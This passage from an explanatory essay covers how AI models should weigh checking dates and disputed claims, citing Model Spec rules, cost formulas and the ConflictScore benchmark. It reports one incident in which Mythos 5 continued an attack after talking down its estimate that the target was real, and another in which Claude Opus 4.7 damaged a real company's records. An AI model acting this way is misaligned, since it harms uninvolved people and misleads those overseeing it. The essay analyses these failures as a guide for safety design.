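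Training probably accounts for some of the improvement. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that reward respecting limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model should report failure. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

None of these tests measures how readily a model accepts an unfamiliar date. Phan and Nguyen's test with an outdated system prompt doesn't measure this either, because Claude Opus 5.5 had already learned about January 2025 in training.

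### Treating effects as real

A model that can't rule out a simulation can still act as though its surroundings are real. OpenAI published its revised Model Spec in October 2026, partly because its models now take more consequential actions. Under one rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model must assume that any side effects it causes are real, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. A task that resembles a simulation, a training run or an evaluation is no exception, and neither is one that somebody has merely called a test. The rule has root-level authority, the highest in OpenAI's ranking.

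The rule makes sense because a model that treats an exercise as real may fail the exercise, but one that treats a real system as an exercise may harm people who never agreed to take part. If that harm would be 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, a 1 percent chance that the system is real is enough reason to stop. During the replayed incident, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it gave an estimate of 5 percent. When they asked why it was still going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most. Under OpenAI's rule, neither estimate would have justified continuing.

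Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. The wording matters in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model damaged a real company's records because it mistook that company for its assigned target. The damage could count as a side effect, since nobody had asked for it, or as a direct effect, since the model was attacking what it took to be its target.

The exception for explicit instructions is also a weak point. Security testers need it, because a model that treated every practice machine as someone's property would be useless to them. But the people who ran Anthropic's exercises thought the environment was closed, so they could have told the model in good faith that no effects were real, and the rule would then have given no protection. Limiting the exception to named machines would be safer, because the model would still have to treat effects on any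 other machine as real.

For dates, the rule would help most when a model acts. An agent whose reasoning treats December 2026 as fictional should still take care when it books a flight for that month, because the charge will be real. It is less clear that the rule would stop a model from presenting invented events as news, unless misleading the reader counts as a side effect. Including the rule in the Spec also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. Cornelißen cites OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

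## When should a model check a claim, and what should it say if doubt remains?

A model that is unsure about a date or an event can often look it up before it answers or acts. This takes time and money, so it shouldn't do so for every sentence. A check is worth making if:

chance of error × harm of the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Whether a model should check a claim depends heavily on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and that a search would catch 90 percent of such errors and cost 10 cents, including the user's wait. If a wrong answer would cost the user a $200 plane ticket, the search saves 0.03 × $200 × 0.9 = $5.40 on average, so the model should search. If a wrong answer would do only $1 of harm, the search saves 2.7 cents on average, so the model should just answer.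 The search is worth its cost once the chance of error passes about 0.06 percent for the $200 mistake, or 11 percent for the $1 mistake.

A check is also useful only if it could change the answer. If a country's entry rules were the same in March 2025 and December 2026, the travel assistant doesn't need to find out which month it is. It can avoid unnecessary checks by first working out whether the disputed fact affects the answer.

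### Three signs that a check is worthwhile

The first sign that a claim needs checking is that the fact changes quickly. FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions that Vu and colleagues published in 2023, sorted facts into those that never change, those that change over several years and those that change within a year, with a separate class for questions based on a false premise. These classes are still a reasonable starting point, but they don't account for the age of the model's information. If a fact changes at random, once every T years on average, the chance that it has changed since the model's information was current, t years ago, is 1 − e^(−t/T).

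| Fact, and how often it might change | Information one hour old | One month old | Two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel price, daily | 4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Visa fee, every two years | under 0.01% | 4% | 63% |
| Capital city, every 500 years | almost 0% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

With $1 at stake, the model should look up the hotel price if its figure is more than about three hours old, and the visa fee if its figure is more than about three months old. With $200 at stake, it should look up even the capital city if its information is two years old.

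Conflict between sources is another sign that a claim needs checking. When the travel assistant had a prompt from March 2025 and one page from November 2026, the later date was more likely to be right but still had a 36 percent chance of being wrong. A second search would save 32 cents on average, even with only $1 at stake.

Checking a claim matters more when the action that depends on it is irreversible. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to prefer reversible actions, to back up files before an irreversible step and to try a dry run where possible. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. An agent that is unsure of the date could similarly book a refundable ticket, which would reduce the harm of a mistake and therefore the need to check.

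### What each check can settle

| Check | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Clock tool | The current date and time | The user's time zone, or whether an event has happened |
| Search | Whether anyone has reported an event, and whether newer pages exist | Private matters, and often very recent or local ones |
| Opening the page | When a rule takes effect, whom it covers and what the snippet left out | Whether the rule has changed since |
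| Asking the user | What they want, where they are and where they heard a claim | Whether a claim about public events is true |

Asking users whether their own claim is true is almost useless, because they will usually repeat it. It is better to ask where they read it, since they may supply a link.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model should first try to fill a gap from the context or from trusted outside sources, such as files and the web, and ask the user only as a last resort. Anthropic seems to have moved the same way. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks Boost Safety and Tool Use*, its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 favors searches, location lookups and calendar checks over questions to the user. Claude should make a reasonable assumption unless it can't answer at all, for instance because the user forgot an attachment. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison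 from April 2026, shows a new section called "search_first" at the top of the prompt's rules on behavior.

Anthropic's published prompts are a limited guide to when Claude will search. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would, which is a sensible fallback when Claude can't check anything online. Such a person would know who held an office in May and that there might have been an election since.

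An operator can make some searches unnecessary by putting a recent event into the prompt. The prompt for the model before Opus 4.7 stated that Donald Trump had been president since January 20, 2025. Anthropic dropped that line for Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026. This approach works for one or two events that users often ask about, but each line can become outdated, just as a date written in the prompt can.

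### An agent with a deadline

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to file a company's annual return. Its clock gives the date as December 12, 2026, and the operator's instructions give the deadline as December 15. The company's owner writes that a new rule has moved the deadline to January 31 and asks the agent to wait for the final accounts. The penalty for filing late is $500. If owners are wrong about such a rule 10 percent of the time and a check catches 90 percent of their mistakes, the check saves $45 on average, far more than a few searches and a minute of the owner's time would cost.

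The agent first confirms the date in the time zone of the filing office. It then searches the tax authority's site for "annual return deadline 2026", leaving out "extended to January 31" so that the search doesn't favor pages that repeat the owner's version. It opens the authority's page and finds that the extension is real but covers only companies in two counties hit by floods. No public page shows whether the extension applies to this company, so the agent has a good reason to ask the owner where the company is registered.

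If the owner doesn't reply by December 15, the agent shouldn't file on its own initiative, because OpenAI's 2025 Spec requires an agent to stay within the agreed scope of its task even if going beyond it seems to serve the user. It would do better to ask for permission on December 12, with a message such as "If I haven't heard from you by noon on the 15th, may I file with provisional figures?" Filing provisional figures is safe only if the authority accepts corrections later. The message should also state what the agent will send and to whom, which OpenAI asks for before any sensitive or irreversible action.

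If the owner reads all this and still wants to wait, the agent should wait, since the owner would pay the penalty. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position in the 2026 Spec as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. The case would be easier if the owner had reported an earlier deadline, because the agent could then file early at little risk, provided the figures were ready.

An agent's permission can also depend on the date. OpenAI's suggested record of an agent's scope has a "latest_time" field, and every scope must include a timer after which the agent stops. An agent with an outdated clock could keep working after its permission had ended.

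### Searching too little and too much

Models don't yet follow this kind of rule reliably. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* found that some skip checks they need and others repeat checks they don't. Agents also tend not to call a clock when they've been given a time, but a model should first consider whether that time came from a clock or from text someone typed months ago.

The rule also requires estimating the chance of error, and a model's own estimate can be far too low. A model as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro would skip the searches it most needs. An operator can avoid relying on the model's confidence by listing topics that always require a search, such as prices, entry rules and current office holders.

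### Wording an answer when doubt remains

If a search doesn't settle the matter, the model has to decide how much doubt to express. OpenAI's 2025 Spec advises it to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The Spec ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

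A ranking of outcomes doesn't show when to hedge, because that depends on how far apart their values are. Suppose a confident answer is worth 10 points if right and −10 if wrong, a hedged answer is worth 8 if right and −4 if wrong, and declining to answer is worth 0. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect 20p − 10 points from a confident answer and 12p − 4 from a hedged one. It should answer confidently if p is above 75 percent, hedge between 33 and 75 percent, and decline below 33 percent. If wrong answers do ten times as much harm, it should answer confidently only above about 97 percent and decline below about 83 percent. OpenAI prefers that the model express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and quote such figures only if someone asks for them.

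Saying what date a figure is from is often more useful than hedging it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good answer follows a web search and begins "As of January 8, 2025", while the bad one gives the 2022 census figure as the current population. But the good answer gives the population as "approximately 6,972,807", although OpenAI elsewhere asks for round numbers when the model is unsure. It also leaves out the census, which counted about 860,000 fewer people. A better answer would be "About 7 million, according to an estimate from January 2025 based on UN data, though the 2022 census counted 6.1 million." The reader can then see that the sources disagree and choose the figure that suits their purpose.

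The travel assistant could write: "You need a visa, according to the immigration authority's page from November 2026. Visitors could enter without one until April 10, 2025." It doesn't have to mention the date in its prompt, because the traveler needs only the rule. According to Cornelißen, under the 2026 Spec a model should avoid using or mentioning context merely because it is there, but should answer fully and accurately if the user asks how it used that context.

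If the conflict affects the answer and the model can't resolve it, the answer should describe it: "The authority's page lists a visa requirement from December 1. The embassy's page, which has no date, still lists visa-free entry. I'd apply for the visa, or call the embassy before booking." This answer names both sources, gives the available date, and recommends the safer choice. "Entry rules may vary" would be shorter but wouldn't help the traveler decide what to do.

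Some answers go straight into other software, which can't use a paragraph of explanation. In such cases, OpenAI wants the model to keep to the requested format and proceed despite some ambiguity. An operator who wants to hear about doubts should therefore include a place for them in the format, such as a field for the source's date and another that flags the record for human review.

### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

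*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models acknowledge that their sources disagree. A language model splits a response into single claims and, for each claim, labels every source document as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of a response's claims that are in conflict. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all the claims. Lower scores are better.

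A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, which rewards careful wording. In the researchers' example, pages about severe allergies conflict with the claim that everyone should get vaccinated, but all the pages support the claim that most people should, with exceptions for allergies.

The method found 90 percent of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 examples and reported a conflict in 2 percent of the cases without one. For each of 100 contentious subjects, the team then gave three models web pages that disagreed and asked for a three-paragraph report. When the models had no advice on handling disagreement, 51 to 54 percent of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by one or two percentage points. Detailed rules did no better, and the share for Qwen3 32B rose from 54 to 56 percent with them.

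These scores probably exaggerate the problem. If a report says that the authority requires a visa and the embassy doesn't, the method may split the sentence into two claims, each with one document for it and one against it. Both then count as conflicts, although the reader can see the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed rules, which asked for attribution, didn't help. A developer who tuned a product to lower its score might therefore make it less likely to name its sources. The score also gives a conspiracy site the same weight as a government office.

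In a second experiment, four models used ten Google results for each question to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers then showed each model the conflicts between its answer and the search results and had it answer again. Overall accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 points when the models were simply told to weigh the evidence.

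| Model | First answers wrong, all questions | First answers wrong, where sources conflicted | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 17% | 37% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 18% | 64% | 4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 19% | 18% | 49% | 2% |

For three of the four models, a conflict between sources hardly raised the chance that the first answer was wrong. Many web pages repeat popular myths, so sources may disagree even when the model has the right answer. Conflict is probably a better warning sign for recent events, where one page is often older than another, but this experiment doesn't test that.

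The last column shows that a check can make an answer worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal too. The rule for when to check should therefore subtract the harm done when a check spoils a right answer. At GPT-4.1 mini's rates, a second look improves accuracy only if the first answer has more than about a 9 percent chance of being wrong. At a 3 percent chance, it would spoil more than three right answers for each wrong one it corrected. Checking a working clock or the page of the authority that made the rule should spoil far fewer right answers than a second look at ten mixed search results.

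### Correcting a user without a quarrel

OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on what the user seems to believe, but that the model shouldn't argue with the user. In its example, a user says the Earth is flat. The model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere and asks why the user brought it up. If the user shows interest, the model explains how ships disappear over the horizon. If the user only repeats the claim, the model restates the scientific consensus, adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone, and stops there.

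A model should be more modest about recent events than about the shape of the Earth, because the user may know something that the model can't find. If a user writes that a country has abolished its visa requirement, the model could answer: "The parliament's site shows that the lower house passed the bill on December 1. I couldn't find a vote in the upper house. Did you see a report of one?" This answer corrects the likely mistake, gives the user something to verify, and allows for news from the past hour. It also puts the correction first, because users can miss one that follows words of agreement.

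A model that searched for an event and found nothing should say "I found no report of this as of 3 p.m." rather than "That didn't happen," because the first statement stays true even if a report appears at 4 p.m. Similarly, Gemini 3, whose search tool was off, could have avoided its argument with Karpathy by writing that its training data ended in 2024 and that it couldn't check the articles, then using November 2025 as the date.

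### Keeping a fictional date honest

An operator may want the model to use a date that both know is false. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows untrue statements when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, such as invented government statistics in a satirical article. A museum could likewise have the model play a guide in July 1963 who describes an August speech as still to come, since no visitor would take this for current news.

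The 1963 setting becomes a problem when a visitor asks the guide whether the museum is open tomorrow. This is a sincere question about the present, so the model should step out of the story for a sentence and give the real opening hours. If it doesn't know the real date, it should say so and refer the visitor to the museum's website. It can then resume the story.

OpenAI gives developers more room than this. In one of its examples, a developer tells a bot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the bot may tell users that it isn't sure. But only an explicit instruction can override the default of honesty. A line such as "Today is July 1, 1963" isn't an instruction to deceive anyone, so the model shouldn't treat it as permission to give a visitor the wrong opening day. OpenAI also warns developers that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

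### Does this make a model slow and tiresome?

A user who asks a simple question doesn't want to wait for three searches and then read two paragraphs of caveats. The rule for checking supports this objection. If a model ran the 10-cent search on 1,000 of the $1 questions, it would spend $100 to save $27. Comparing sources carefully can be even slower. The conflict detector took almost ten seconds per example in Liu and colleagues' tests.

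Too many questions can also make people less safe. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that a user who has to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything. The owner of the bookkeeping company might then approve the wrong filing without reading the message. Similarly, if a model adds "my information may be out of date" to every answer, the disclaimer can't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

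The objection applies much more strongly to hedging and questions than to checks the user never sees. Calling a clock takes a moment, and one call is enough for a whole conversation unless it lasts for hours. A search can run while the model writes the parts of its answer that don't depend on it. When an ambiguity is minor, the model usually only needs to state its assumption. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model lists those in Rochester, New York, and offers to switch if the user meant another Rochester.

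The 2026 Spec keeps this approach. Cornelißen reports that when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. Deciding what counts as "costly" is harder. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An operator knows the stakes better than the model does and can set the threshold in the prompt. A travel company might tell its assistant to answer questions about the weather from a single search, to open the official page for anything about visas, and to ask the customer before buying a non-refundable ticket.
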